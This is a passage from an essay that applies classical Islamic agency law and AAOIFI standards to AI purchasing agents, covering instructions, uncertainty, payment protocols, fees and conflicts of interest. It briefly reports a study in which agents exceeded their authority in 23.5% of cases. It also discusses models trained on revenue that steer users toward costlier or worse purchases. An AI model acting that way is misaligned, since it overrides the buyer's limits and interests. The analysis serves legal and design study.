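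By the same reasoning, a student who asks in August for a laptop for college needn't add that it should work or arrive before Christmas. But she does need to make the kind clear. The Mejelle distinguishes kinds by material, purpose and manufacture, so the wool and skin of the same sheep are different kinds. A laptop and a tablet probably are too. A Chromebook, a cheap laptop built mainly for web applications, might even be a different kind from the laptop an engineering student needs for design software.

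### General authority

A principal can avoid these requirements by leaving the choice to the agent. An order for striped cloth is void, but it becomes valid if the principal adds that the agent may buy whatever sort he thinks fit. Presumably this is because someone who asks only for striped cloth may well have a particular sort in mind, which the agent can only guess at. Someone who says that any sort will do either has no such preference or has at least agreed not to complain if the agent doesn't meet it.

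The schools disagree about how general an agency can be. Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century jurist known in Europe as Averroes, reports that Malik allowed a general agency, while al-Shafi'i rejected it as gharar and allowed only acts that the principal had named and defined. Ibn Rushd was a Maliki, but he thought al-Shafi'i had the better argument from analogy. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, held that a man cannot appoint an agent for all his affairs but can appoint one to sell all his property. For the purchase of a house, he required the principal to name the quarter and the street but not the price. He was stricter than the Mejelle about location and more lenient about price.

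AAOIFI accepts general agency within limits. In the text that IM Research reproduces, a general agent may dispose of the principal's assets in any way except by giving them away, provided that he looks after her interest and follows custom. Standard 23 also allows "absolute" agency, where the principal sets no particular restrictions. Even then, the agent may not buy above the market price, and he needs her prior consent for barter or deferred payment. This partly meets al-Shafi'i's concern, because the principal has a known standard for judging what the agent does, even though she doesn't know in advance what that will be.

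The dispute has little effect on a single purchase. If the user tells Muse to buy one laptop of its choice, the act and the kind of item are both clear, and al-Nawawi might well have accepted the instruction. An instruction to handle the household's shopping from now on comes much closer to the general agency that his school rejects.

### Three ways to order a laptop

Suppose the user writes, "Get me a computer for college." The appointment fails the test in Article 1468 because desktops, laptops and tablets are all computers, and she has given no price. An agent who knew her could guess that she wants a laptop, but he would still have to know whether she can spend $300 or $2,000. The gap is hardly minor under AAOIFI's test either, because it could easily lead to a dispute. Asking her budget and confirming that she means a laptop would cure the defect under the Mejelle.

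A limited version might be: "Buy a used laptop for at most $1,000, including tax and delivery. It must run the design software on my course list and have no cracks. Buy from a seller who accepts returns, and have it here by 20 August. Pay with my debit card, not on credit. If nothing fits, ask me." The first sentence gives the kind and the price, which is enough under the Mejelle. The rest prevents disputes that would otherwise have to be settled under the law by guessing what she meant. But each condition removes some sellers from the search, so a user who adds too many may end up with a worse laptop or none.

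The general version is "Buy whatever used laptop you think best, at whatever price you think right." This is valid under the Mejelle, and under Standard 23 it binds the agent to the market price. But a fairly priced $2,800 gaming laptop can still be absurd for a student with $1,000 in the bank, so Standard 23 also requires an agent given such discretion to consider the principal's circumstances. A human agent who knows her can do that, but software given only this instruction can't. The general version therefore depends most on the information the software already has about her.

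The instruction must also be lawful, which rules out forbidden goods and lending at interest. A laptop is a lawful purchase, but a standing order for groceries could include sweets made with pork gelatine. Paying for the laptop could still involve interest, since many shops offer instalment plans at checkout and some charge it. A user who objects to interest should tell the agent to avoid it or, more simply, to pay by debit card.

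The older rule on credit is wrong for instalment plans that raise the price. Under Article 1479 of the Mejelle, a purchase on credit binds the principal even if he told the agent to pay cash, because paying later is to his advantage. That is true only if the price stays the same. If the plan adds 18% a year, the user loses that advantage, whatever his or her religion. AAOIFI's requirement of consent, if it covers purchases as well as sales, suits modern instalment plans better.

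### Almajid's argument from ignorance

Even with the limited instruction, the user won't know which laptop she is buying until her agent has bought it. Almajid argues that this can make the sale void, because a buyer must know the kind, quantity, quality and price of what they are buying. If a simple program buys a plane ticket within a price range the user has set, the jurists would tolerate the small uncertainty about the exact price. But a highly autonomous program completes the whole purchase without the user, who "would normally lack very substantial details" of what she is buying. Almajid concludes that the gharar (uncertainty) is then excessive.

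The same argument would invalidate most purchases by human agents. When the Prophet gave Urwah a dinar to buy a sheep, he didn't know which sheep he would get or exactly what it would cost. Nobody has ever held that such a sale is uncertain, because the agent who made the bargain knew its terms, and his knowledge was enough. Almajid's argument therefore also needs the premise that software cannot know the terms on the user's behalf. He argues elsewhere that software lacks the capacity to be an agent, but then the argument from gharar is not a separate objection, because it works only for someone who already accepts that claim.

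The argument is also wrong to assume that uncertainty rises with autonomy, because the user's uncertainty depends on the limits she sets. A very capable program that must buy a certain model in a certain condition for $900 to $950 leaves her with almost no uncertainty, while a crude one with no spending limit can leave her uncertain about everything that matters.

Almajid could reply that if the operator is the agent, none of its staff knows about the laptop either, so nobody knows the terms at the moment of sale. This is a real difference from Urwah's case, but it matters less if the rule is meant to prevent disputes and one-sided gains. The listing, price, seller and delivery date are all on record when the app pays, and either side can look them up. In the sale of the stray animal, the parties had no way to look up whether the buyer would ever find it. If a listing's only description is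 "laptop, works", the sale may well be too uncertain, but it would be just as uncertain if her nephew had bought it.

Almajid acknowledged in 2010 that the fully autonomous programs he discussed were hypothetical. Such programs now exist, but most products on sale in 2026 require the user's approval before they pay. A user who reads an order before approving it knows its terms, so Almajid's objection applies only to purchases made without approval.

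### What price limits and inspection can repair

A price limit caps what the user can lose, but it addresses only uncertainty about the price. An agent with a $1,000 limit could still buy a laptop with a dying battery. To address ignorance about the goods themselves, the jurists developed the option of inspection (*khiyar al-ru'ya*), a buyer's right to reject goods when he first sees them.

The schools differ about when a buyer needs the option to cancel after seeing the goods. According to Almajid, Shafi'is want the buyer to see the goods before the sale. Most jurists accept a careful description of absent goods and give the buyer the option as well. Malikis allow the sale of something whose kind the buyer doesn't know, as long as he has this option, and Hanafis give it to him whether or not the contract mentions it. Almajid sets the time limit at three days after seeing the goods, citing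 a hadith in which the Prophet tells a man to say, when he trades, that he has a choice for three days. That hadith is a better fit for an option the buyer negotiates than for one he has automatically.

The option would answer much of Almajid's own objection, because a user who can send the laptop back is not stuck with something she knew nothing about. It would not solve the problem of an unknown delivery date, which he says jurists agree is excessive gharar, because she cannot reject a laptop that never arrives.

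Buying through an agent complicates the buyer's option to reject goods on seeing them, because somebody has looked at the goods before the user does. The Mejelle's rules on sale treat a buying agent's inspection as the principal's own, while a messenger's inspection leaves the buyer's option intact. If an app that viewed twelve photographs counts as an agent that has inspected the laptop, the user has lost her right to reject it. It would be more sensible to treat photographs supplied by the seller as a description, whoever looks at them, and to hold that the first inspection takes place when she opens the box.

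Consumer law sometimes provides a similar right. British rules that Almajid cites gave consumers seven working days to cancel a distance purchase, and later rules extended this to fourteen days. Both sets of rules cover only purchases from businesses, but many used laptops come from private sellers. The limited instruction requires that the seller accept returns, so the user gets by contract the right that the Hanafis would have given her by law.

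### Signed instructions in payment systems

Payment companies are now building systems in which the user signs her instruction and others can check it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. Google says the second version adds payments made when the user isn't present. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on standards for purchases by AI agents, which would draw on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related format from Mastercard.

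Without such a record, the user generally has to complete the checkout manually. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, part of a protocol that connects shopping software to retailers, requires this unless the AP2 extension is in use.

AP2's *Flow Examples* explains how a purchase works when the user is absent. The user describes the task, and the AI purchasing agent turns it into two "open mandates", one listing conditions on the goods and the other conditions on the payment. A separate screen shows her the mandates, and she can leave once she has signed them, for instance with a fingerprint. When the agent has filled a basket, the shop signs the order details, and the agent signs closed versions of both mandates with its own key. The shop checks the order against her conditions on the goods, and the company that holds her card details checks the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires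 deterministic code to perform these checks and bars language models from running the signing screen.

In classical agency, the principal states the instruction and the agent accepts it. Here the roles are reversed because the software drafts the instruction for the user to accept, so a misunderstanding can end up in the document that is supposed to catch it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the software to repeat back its interpretation of the user's request before she signs. This works only if she reads the screen, but it is good practice for human agents too.

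The conditions that the user can sign are narrower than those in the Mejelle. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two conditions for the goods, a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable items. Each item has an identifier, which will often be the shop's stock number. This works well for new shoes, because the identifier in AP2's example includes the size, so an order for the wrong size would fail the check. A used laptop usually has no such number until somebody lists it for sale, and the number then applies only to that laptop. The user therefore can't sign a list of acceptable laptops before the agent has found any. If she leaves the list out, her signature covers only the price and perhaps the shop, and an order for something other than a laptop could pass the check.

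An earlier version came closer to the Mejelle. According to PayPal, it let a user approve a budget, a timing or a category of product in advance, and a category is roughly what Article 1468 calls a kind. The current version lets developers define further requirements, so someone could add back the category or set a minimum condition for the goods, but they would have to specify exactly how a computer should test it. An instruction like "no cracks", which is easy to give a nephew, is hard to test in deterministic code that has only a listing to check.

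Limits on payment are easier to specify. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a minimum and maximum amount, a total budget for repeated purchases, a list of payees, a range of dates and a list of permitted cards or accounts. A user who wants to avoid interest can permit only her debit card. But if she permits a credit card, none of the defined conditions covers whether she will pay the balance on time or be charged interest.

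Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) separates what computers can enforce from what they can't. Payment systems verify the amount, payee and merchant, while the brand, colour and size are only informational. One example is an order for a racket and some balls from a named shop for under $300. "Some balls" would be acceptable under the Mejelle, since a buyer of corn may give a price instead of a quantity. But the $300 limit covers both items, so the software could stay within it by buying a cheap racket and two hundred balls.

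If a shop cannot tell whether an order meets the user's conditions, AP2 lets it return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase. The documentation gives the example of a request that names no specific product. For used goods, this might happen with nearly every order, which would make the autonomous mode of little use.

The signed record is still useful after the event. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of retailers' websites, notes that card networks now have rules for purchases by AI agents, and that a dispute can depend on what the software was shown and accepted. But a valid signature doesn't establish a valid appointment. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show technical authorisation but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. If a ten-year-old signs with his mother's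 phone, the signature will pass the cryptographic check even if he had no authority to appoint an agent.

### Whether AI agents ask

The signed conditions leave out most of the description, so a lot depends on whether the software detects that an instruction is incomplete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that closely resembles the Mejelle's treatment of striped cloth. Before each step in a simulated shop, the model rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 means that the request leaves open a choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. The model is instructed to consider whether a real user would be happy with any product that fits the words. If she would, she has in effect given it general authority, but otherwise it should ask her.

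Models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested them on 662 shopping tasks in which the user left some requirements unstated at first. Each model could take up to 100 steps and ask up to ten rounds of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked in every task, almost at the start. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi and MiniMax ran 15 to 17 searches per task and asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks, usually after the halfway point. Opus found an acceptable product most often, while GPT-5.4 met the largest share of the individual requirements. Asking early and often therefore isn't enough by itself. A model that has already searched can ask whether the user would accept a worn case to save $150, which is a better question than any it could have asked before searching.

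Training can make an agent better at deciding when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained a model to do this and tested it on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The model asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions and went ahead on the rest, about one in seven. Across all instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed 83.95% of the time. Other methods asked about as often but were worse at telling which instructions needed a question, and unnecessary questions reduce the work an agent saves its user.

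How often software should ask the user questions depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tells its shopping models that each question uses up some of the shopper's patience and that a purchase she refuses uses up twice as much. By those weights alone, a question is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a refusal by more than 50 percentage points, say from 70% to below 20%. That may be reasonable when the shopper can refuse an item on the spot. If a bad laptop costs the user $40 in return postage, a twenty-second question is worth asking even if it prevents only one bad purchase in fifty. If a private seller won't take the laptop back, the software should ask about almost anything that matters.

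Counting successful purchases can hide the problem, because a model may guess right. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers examined 78 successes from 112 runs on tasks that called for clarification. For each success, they read everything the model had seen and heard before it chose the item, and recorded whether it had received an answer, had found enough evidence without asking, or had chosen while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items. A human agent who guesses right has also done what his principal wanted, and the purchase may well stand under the Mejelle, but a lucky guess is no evidence that he can be trusted with the next order.

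Asking also assumes that the user has an answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shoppers often have no complete preference to report, and form one from the questions, examples and explanations they receive. A student who doesn't know what memory does can't say whether she needs 16 or 32 gigabytes. The agent helps her more by explaining that her design software will run slowly with 16, and by showing her a machine of each type. The Mejelle's idea of an instruction doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the principal wants something definite and the only difficulty is finding out what. The agent is also helping to decide what she wants, which is harmless only if it has no reason to prefer one answer.

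A clear instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), models exceeded their authority in 23.5% of cases under ordinary pressures, with no attacker involved.

### Whose custom fills the gaps

The Mejelle can allow short instructions because the agent and the principal live in the same place. Both know what "milk" means there, and each knows that the other knows. Anyone who doubts the meaning can ask the neighbours. The agent can also see whether his principal hires out horses or races them.

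A learned model has picked up many customs from its training text, so the user doesn't have to specify that a used laptop should come with a charger, or explain that "for parts" in a listing means broken. In some respects the model may have more information than a neighbour would, especially if the user has connected her email and past orders. EComAgentBench identifies unstated requirements as the main source of difficulty in its tasks, but this is only indirect evidence about custom, because many such requirements are personal and a neighbour could miss them too.

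The greater difficulty is that the model has learned the customs of many places. A buyer in Manchester expects a British keyboard and a price that includes tax. A buyer in Chicago expects an American keyboard and knows that the shop will add tax at the end, so it is unclear whether her $1,000 limit includes it. In Jeddah, anyone who sends out for sweets means sweets without pork gelatine. A user in California may mean the same, but the software can't infer that from local custom. If the model assumes whatever was most common in its training data, it may be applying the customs of a place where the user doesn't live.

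The custom that the Mejelle relies on also changes slowly and in public, whereas an operator can change a model's defaults overnight without anyone outside the company noticing. A user whose one-line order produced a good laptop in June cannot be sure that the software will interpret the same order the same way in December. Operators could reduce this risk by publishing the defaults they want the software to follow. These might state that "used" means fully working, that a price limit includes tax and delivery, and that the software never chooses credit unless the user asks for it. Users could then object to a default before relying on it, and a court could consult the published defaults instead of local custom.

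## Setting the fee

A friend who agrees to look for a laptop as a favour can stop whenever he likes, but a promise of $20 turns the favour into hire and binds him to the job. Both sides must know the fee. Jurists have argued for centuries about how this requirement applies to percentages, bonuses and leftover money, and many AI purchasing agents now earn money for their operators in ways the user never sees.

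### What a fee changes

*Konsep Akad Komisen Dalam Islam Dan Aplikasinya Dalam Sistem Muamalat Semasa* (Wan Azlan and Nor Aini, 2020), a Malay-language review of the law on commission, quotes the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama on precedents for paid and unpaid agency. The Prophet paid the men he sent to collect alms, but he gave Urwah nothing for buying the sheep. Under Article 1467 of the Mejelle, an agent who has agreed on a fee earns it by fulfilling the terms of the agency.

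Payment also adds to the agent's duties. Under Article 1504, someone who sells goods as a favour needn't collect the money from the buyer, as long as he authorises the owner to collect it. A broker or auctioneer, who sells for pay, must collect it himself. By analogy, a free app's duty might end once it has ordered the laptop, while a paid one should also follow up with a seller who hasn't posted it.

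The principal has obligations too. Under Standard 23, if the laptop is destroyed in the post, the user still owes the agent for the work done. The principal also pays expenses such as transport, storage and tax. The contract may not shift these to a paid agent, presumably because nobody would then know how much the agent was really earning. An operator that charged "$20 including delivery" would break this rule, since delivery might cost $5 or $40.

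Because a paid agency is binding, neither side can change its terms alone. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Compendium of Resolutions of the Financial Regulation Advisory Council of Experts* (2022) includes a ruling on an Islamic bank's agreement that let the bank change any term. The council made the bank add that changes need the customer's consent. Software companies often reserve the same power in their terms of service. Under the council's rule, an operator could not raise its fee from $20 to $30 halfway through a search by posting new terms.

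### The forms a fee can take

The simplest fee is a lump sum. In the text that IM Research reproduces, AAOIFI also allows a share of a specified amount of income, or a fee tied to an indicator that the parties check at the start of each period. The fee can also be a share of what the operation produces, or any gain above a specified amount. The principal can add a share of the output to a fixed fee as an incentive. But the parties may not leave the fee open and let the agent take an unspecified part of the principal's money.

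Several of these arrangements leave the amount unknown on the day of the contract. According to the appendix that IM Research reproduces, AAOIFI's scholars accept this because the parties will know the amount later and will then have nothing to dispute. Islamic Finance News gives the example of an agent who rents out the principal's construction machinery for 5% of the gross income. Neither party knows what the agent will earn next month, but anyone can calculate it from the receipts. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Adoption of AAOIFI Shariah Standards Nos. 15, 39 & 46* is stricter about investment agents whose fee follows an index, and requires a maximum and a minimum. A 3% fee on a laptop costing at most $1,000 already has a maximum of $30.

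When the fee depends on custom, Standard 23 sets it at the market rate for similar effort, which is hard to apply to software. A program can read four hundred listings in minutes, while a person might need a weekend, so it isn't clear whose effort counts as similar. A court could look instead at what other apps charge, but several of the largest charge the user nothing.

### "Whatever is more is yours"

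Some classical authorities would have rejected fees that AAOIFI now allows. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, considered an owner who promises a man a certain amount for every dinar the owner's goods fetch, which is an ordinary broker's commission. In the translation in Tohed's *Hadith 1395*, he holds the arrangement invalid because nobody knows how many dinars the goods will fetch, so the wage isn't fixed. Malik wanted the parties to know the amount, whereas AAOIFI requires only that they know how to calculate it.

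One way to set the fee is to tell a broker to sell some cloth for a certain price and keep whatever he gets above it. Al-Bukhari, the ninth-century compiler of hadith, reports in his chapter on brokers' wages (translated in Tohed's *صحيح البخاري*) that Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet, saw no harm in this. Ibn Sirin, an early jurist, agreed, and also allowed the owner and the broker to split the extra. Al-Bukhari supports them with the hadith that Muslims are bound by the conditions they agree to.

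Ibn Abbas did restrict some brokerage. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 2274*, he explains that a townsman must not act as a broker for a bedouin who comes to sell. Jurists usually read this rule as protecting the townspeople, who would lose their bargains if a broker told the bedouin what the town would pay. The rule limits who may use a broker but does not set how the broker is paid.

A modern fatwa, IslamQA's *If he says to the broker*, follows Ibn Abbas and lets a broker keep £5,000 above the owner's price. It adds that Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school, and his contemporary Ishaq compared the arrangement to *mudarabah*, a partnership in which one side supplies the money and the other does the work. The comparison is loose, because the partners in a mudarabah divide all the profit and the owner gains from every extra dinar, whereas the owner of the cloth gets only his price, however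 well the broker does. HMRC's *VAT Finance Manual*, written for British tax staff, draws the same contrast between mudarabah and a type of agency investment in which the investor gets an agreed return, such as 5%, and the bank keeps everything above it.

Malik thought it wrong for a man's pay to depend entirely on profit. Hadith Unlocked gives his ruling on a sale in which the buyer may return whatever he can't resell. Malik argued that the owner has, in effect, hired the buyer to sell the goods and will pay him only out of the profit. If the goods sell at a loss, the buyer has worked for nothing. Malik would have had the owner pay him a wage for his work and take the profit or loss himself.

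### A reward for the result

Malik allowed a broker to risk working for nothing, provided the reward for success was fixed. An owner may promise one dinar if the broker sells the goods at a stated price and nothing if he doesn't. Malik compared this to a reward for bringing back a runaway camel. He said the arrangement was not hire and would be invalid if it were.

Jurists call this contract *ju'alah*. Wan Azlan and Nor Aini trace it to a Quranic verse (12:72) in which officials promise a camel-load of provisions to whoever returns the king's missing cup. They also cite a hadith in which companions of the Prophet treated a chief's venomous bite in return for a flock of sheep. The Prophet approved the bargain and asked for a share. Ibn Qudama justified the contract by arguing that people need it. The owner of a lost animal can't hire someone to find it, because nobody knows how much work that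 will take, and he may not find anyone willing to search for free.

Most Hanafis reject ju'alah because of this uncertainty. Al-Sarkhasi, an eleventh-century Hanafi, held that someone who returns lost property in answer to a public offer has no claim to the reward, because the owner never made a contract with any known person. Al-Jassas, an earlier Hanafi, disagreed.

The State Bank of Pakistan has adopted AAOIFI's standard on ju'alah with its own wording. The offer can go to the public, and nobody has to accept it before starting work. The reward must be known, and the worker earns it only by completing and delivering the job. If the worker fails, the offeror can reclaim any advance. Either side can withdraw at first, but the offeror is bound once the work has begun. One use suggested in the standard is mineral exploration, where the reward depends on finding something, however long it takes.

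Our laptop buyer could offer $20 for delivering a used laptop that runs her design software and has no cracks. She could make the same offer to three apps and pay only the one that delivered first, though she would have to make sure that no more than one of them bought a laptop. The reward protects her from paying for a search that finds nothing. But it gives the operator a reason to go ahead with a doubtful purchase, because the operator earns nothing for honestly reporting that nothing suitable is on sale.

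### Nigeria's ruling on excess profit

The old dispute about the cloth came up again in January 2013, when the Central Bank of Nigeria's council considered an investment product run by an Islamic bank as its customers' agent. The bank's fee was to be whatever the investment earned above the expected profit. The council held that this excess could not be any part of the fee, because an agency is valid only if the fee is known, and the amount of the excess was not. The bank could still receive the excess as an incentive, which the council treated as a conditional gift from the customer.

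The council cited AAOIFI's Standard 23 in support, but the English text is hard to reconcile with the ruling. Clause 4/2/5 allows the agent's pay to be "any gain in excess of a specific amount of output" and doesn't require any other fee. Only the next clause, 4/2/6, describes a share of the output as an addition to a fixed fee. In its appendix, AAOIFI defends the addition because the fixed part remains known, which is close to the Nigerian reasoning, but it doesn't separately defend a fee consisting only of the excess.

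Other regulators agree with Nigeria. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2015) allows an investment agent a flat fee, or a flat fee plus a share of the profit, and says the flat fee is due even if the investment makes a loss. Pakistan's version of AAOIFI's Standard 46, on investment agency, lets the agent take all or part of the excess "in addition to his fee".

Malik's reason explains the Nigerian rule better than ignorance of the amount does. An agent paid only from the excess may do a year of competent work for nothing, whereas an agent paid a percentage of the return earns something whenever there is a return. Ignorance of the amount can't be the whole reason because, according to Nigeria Communications Week, the same central bank planned to charge investors in its own securities a percentage of the underlying return, which nobody knows in advance either. The planned fee was 10% of the return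 on investments of up to 30 days, falling to 2.5% on the longest.

Calling the excess a gift is also strained, because the agent takes it himself, which people don't usually do with gifts. The Islamic Finance News column *determination of the wakalah profit and wakeels incentive* explains that the agent has no right to the profit, but that an agreement with an incentive lets him deduct the incentive before he passes the rest on. The schools also disagree about the legal basis. Shafi'is reject gifts that depend on a future event, while Malikis and Hanafis accept them. AAOIFI's scholars suggest ju'alah as another basis, which most Hanafis reject.

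Another view is that the law can overlook uncertainty in an addition that it would not overlook in the main fee. This is the most useful of the three explanations because, without it, an agent could charge $1 plus everything above the threshold and satisfy the Nigerian rule on paper. If the addition has to be secondary, the fixed fee must be a substantial part of the pay.

### Five fees for one laptop

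Most of the classical examples involve agents who sell. A percentage fee gives an agent a reason to raise the price, which is what a seller wants but the opposite of what a buyer wants. The table shows what the laptop buyer's agent would earn under five arrangements, with the fee counted separately from the price.

| Fee | Laptop costs $1,000 | Laptop costs $800 | Laptop costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
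| Flat $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 3% of the price | $30 | $24 | $15 |
| Half of the saving below $1,000 | $0 | $100 | $250 |
| All of the saving below $1,000 | $0 | $200 | $500 |
| $15 plus a tenth of the saving | $15 | $35 | $65 |

The flat fee gives the agent no reason to prefer an expensive laptop or to hunt for a cheap one. If each further hour of searching is a burden to him, he does best to stop at the first laptop that meets the instruction.

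If the fee is 3% of the purchase price, an agent that saves the user $200 loses $6. A human agent would probably not risk a customer's trust for $6, but an operator whose software makes a million such purchases loses $6 million, enough for someone at the company to notice.

A fee of half the saving below $1,000 can reward the agent for buying a worse laptop, because the fee depends only on the price. Suppose an $800 laptop is worth $950 to the user, and a $500 one with a worn battery is worth $550. If the agent buys the $800 laptop, it earns $100 and the user spends $900 in all, which leaves her $50 better off. If it buys the $500 one, it earns $250 and she spends $750, which leaves her $200 worse off.

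The formula also uses her spending limit as an estimate of the laptop's value. If laptops like the one she wants normally sell for $800, the agent earns $100 for paying the normal price. She could avoid this by naming a lower limit, but then he might find no laptop he can buy. A bonus measured against the fair value of the particular laptop would be more sensible, though someone would have to establish that value.

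Letting a buying agent keep the whole saving is the equivalent of the bargain over the cloth, but it is much worse for the user than for the cloth's owner. The owner knows exactly what he is selling, so the broker can increase his own profit only by raising the price. A buying agent can also increase his profit by accepting worse goods. The user spends $1,000 either way, and the agent earns most by buying the worst laptop that she can't refuse.

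A modest fixed fee with a small bonus gives the agent some reason to haggle and would satisfy the Nigerian council. But it still pays the agent $30 more for buying the $500 laptop than the $800 one. The user could reduce the temptation to buy the cheaper laptop by paying the bonus only if she keeps the laptop for two weeks.

### Who pays for AI purchasing agents

None of the big products charges users per purchase. OpenAI relies on subscriptions for Dots, starting at $20 a month, and Meta relies on charges to sellers for Muse. Amazon, which owns Alexa for Shopping, takes a commission from independent sellers in its store and sells them advertising. Google earns most of its money from advertising.

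A subscription comes closest to the classical rule. The user knows the price, the period and who receives the money, as she would if she hired someone by the month. The amount of work is less certain, because the agent might buy one laptop or run thirty errands for the same $20, and an operator could reduce the service by limiting each subscriber's use. Like the flat fee, a subscription doesn't make expensive laptops more profitable for the operator, but it makes long searches less profitable, since the operator pays for the extra computing and the subscriber pays the same price.

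Commission from sellers is harder to judge. Suppose the seller of a $940 laptop pays the operator 5%, or $47. The user probably pays part of that through the price, but the checkout screen may not show it. If the $47 is the fee for acting as her agent, it breaks the rule, because she doesn't know the amount or how to calculate it. It also resembles the unspecified share of the principal's money that AAOIFI forbids an agent to take.

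A company that earns $47 because the shopper bought a laptop isn't doing her a favour in the ordinary sense, even if she pays no fee. The operator could argue that it is, since the Mejelle recognises unpaid agents and shoppers customarily pay nothing to use these apps, but the maxim that contracts follow their meaning counts against this. IslamQA's fatwa doesn't help the operator either. The broker in that case could hide his £5,000 from the buyer because he was working for the seller. An AI purchasing agent is supposed to work for the buyer, so she has to know what the operator earns from her purchase.

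Disclosure could fix this defect. Before the user starts, the operator could show her a notice such as "this seller pays us 5% of the price", so that she knows how to calculate the fee, and then show the $47 on the screen where she approves the purchase. AAOIFI's scholars accept a fee that becomes known later, as long as it leaves nothing to dispute. Disclosure would not stop the operator from steering her towards sellers who pay more, which is a separate fault.

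Advertising revenue is further from a known fee. A shop may pay for a place in the search results, for a click, or for a year's campaign, and the operator may not know how much of that money came from one laptop purchase. It could tell the user that advertisers pay for the service, but it could not give her a formula for calculating the amount. Advertising revenue therefore fails the rule as payment for an agency. An operator could separate the two businesses by selling advertisements elsewhere and keeping them out of the results its purchasing software uses, which would make it more plausible to call the agency free.

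The user may also pay with her data. Wan Azlan and Nor Aini report a rule that anything that can be the price in a sale can also be a wage, if it has value and the parties know its quantity. Information about what people buy clearly has commercial value, but its quantity is harder to establish. "The record of this purchase, kept for a year to improve our product search" may be definite enough to count as a wage. Permission to use anything in her email for any business purpose is too indefinite, because neither side knows what is there or what it will be worth. Data that the operator uses only to do the job, such as her address and budget, is not a fee, like the money she gives a human agent to buy the laptop.

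Operators can combine these sources of income. A subscriber who pays $20 a month might not know that a seller also pays the operator $47 for the laptop sale. The fee is known in a useful sense only if she knows everything the operator gains from acting for her.

### A fee doesn't motivate software

All these calculations assume that the agent wants the money. A human agent who will earn $100 by getting the price down to $800 has a reason to make another phone call. A learned model gets nothing from the purchase, and how hard it bargains depends on its training, its instructions and the computing time the operator allows it. Telling the model that it can keep half the saving might change its behaviour, since it has learned from text about people who respond to bonuses. But the change would come from the wording, so an empty promise might work just as well.

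The fee does affect the operator, who decides how to train the model, which shops it can search and when it should stop. Suppose an app makes 100,000 purchases a year for a $20 reward each, and 5% fail to meet the user's conditions. The operator would lose $100,000 a year in rewards. Cutting the failure rate to 3% would save $40,000 a year, so the operator has a reason to spend up to about that much on better training or checks. Ju'alah can therefore improve the service for all users, even though withholding one user's $20 has no effect on the software.

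A user's bonus usually has no effect on her own search. If she offers an extra $50 for a better laptop, the operator may take the money while the model searches as it would have anyway. For the bonus to change the search, the operator would have to tie it to something, such as by allowing more search time for larger fees. She would then be buying a longer search, which the operator could more simply sell at a stated price.

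An old fee can also continue to affect an agent's conduct after it has been replaced. An operator that earns commission might train its model by keeping the versions that bring in the most revenue per customer. The model may then learn to favour expensive laptops without anyone having asked for that. If the operator later switches to a flat subscription, the model will keep this preference until somebody finds it and retrains the model. A human broker who moves from commission to salary may keep old habits too, but his reason for them has gone, and he can notice this himself.

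Conversely, an operator that has always charged a flat fee may have trained its model to maximise completed purchases, because they are easy to count. The model could then push the user towards a mediocre laptop as persistently as a salesman on commission. She would know the fee but not how the software tends to behave. To find out, she or an inspector acting for her would need to know which results the operator rewarded in training, and what the finished model does when a cheaper laptop would suit her better.

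## Ruling out conflicts of interest

An agent can charge a known fee and still favour himself, for instance by selling his own goods to the principal. The jurists prohibited the deals in which an agent would be most tempted to do this, rather than relying on catching it afterwards. Some of the prohibitions apply even when the price is fair.

### The forbidden deals

The clearest conflict of interest arises when an agent trades with himself. In the English text on the website Majalla, Article 1488 of the Mejelle invalidates a sale in which a buying agent sells his own property to his principal, and Article 1496 invalidates one in which a selling agent buys his principal's property. Neither article mentions the price. If the user sends her nephew to buy a laptop and he sells her his own, worth $900, for $850, the sale is void. He could instead stop acting as her agent and offer it to her openly.

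The reason is partly formal, since a sale needs an offer from one party and acceptance from another. Ahmad and Khan (2022), in *The Notion of 'Wakalah' in Pre-Modern Islamic Jurisprudence*, quote the Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam's principle that one person can't take both sides of a sale. The reason is also about motive, because a buyer wants a low price and a seller a high one. An agent who is both has to fail one side, and the principal isn't there to object. The jurists call the result *tuhma*, or suspicion, and the principal doesn't have to prove that the agent cheated because suspicion is enough.

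Under Article 1485, an agent sent to buy a specified item can't buy it for himself. Even if he says he is doing so, the item belongs to the principal. He keeps it only if he paid more than the principal's limit, grossly overpaid when there was no limit, or said it was for himself in the principal's presence. Suppose a user tells an app to buy a particular laptop listed at $780, and the operator's refurbishing business buys it first and offers it to her for $940. By analogy with this article, the laptop was already hers at $780.

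She has less protection if she asked only for "a used laptop for at most $1,000". Under Article 1486, if an agent is told simply to buy a horse, the horse he buys belongs to whomever he names at the time. If he names nobody, he can say afterwards that he bought it for his principal, but not once the horse has died or turned out to be defective. The article therefore stops him from passing bad purchases on to his principal but lets him keep a bargain. An operator that searches on behalf of thousands of customers will find many bargains, so a modern rule would have to cover those too.

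The rule on selling to relatives is less strict. Article 1497 bars a selling agent from selling to people whose testimony in his favour a court would reject, chiefly his parents, children and wife. Such a sale is still valid if he gets more than the goods are worth, and a fair price is enough if the principal told him to sell to anyone he liked. The Mejelle follows Abu Hanifa here, whereas his pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani allowed sales to close relatives at a fair price.

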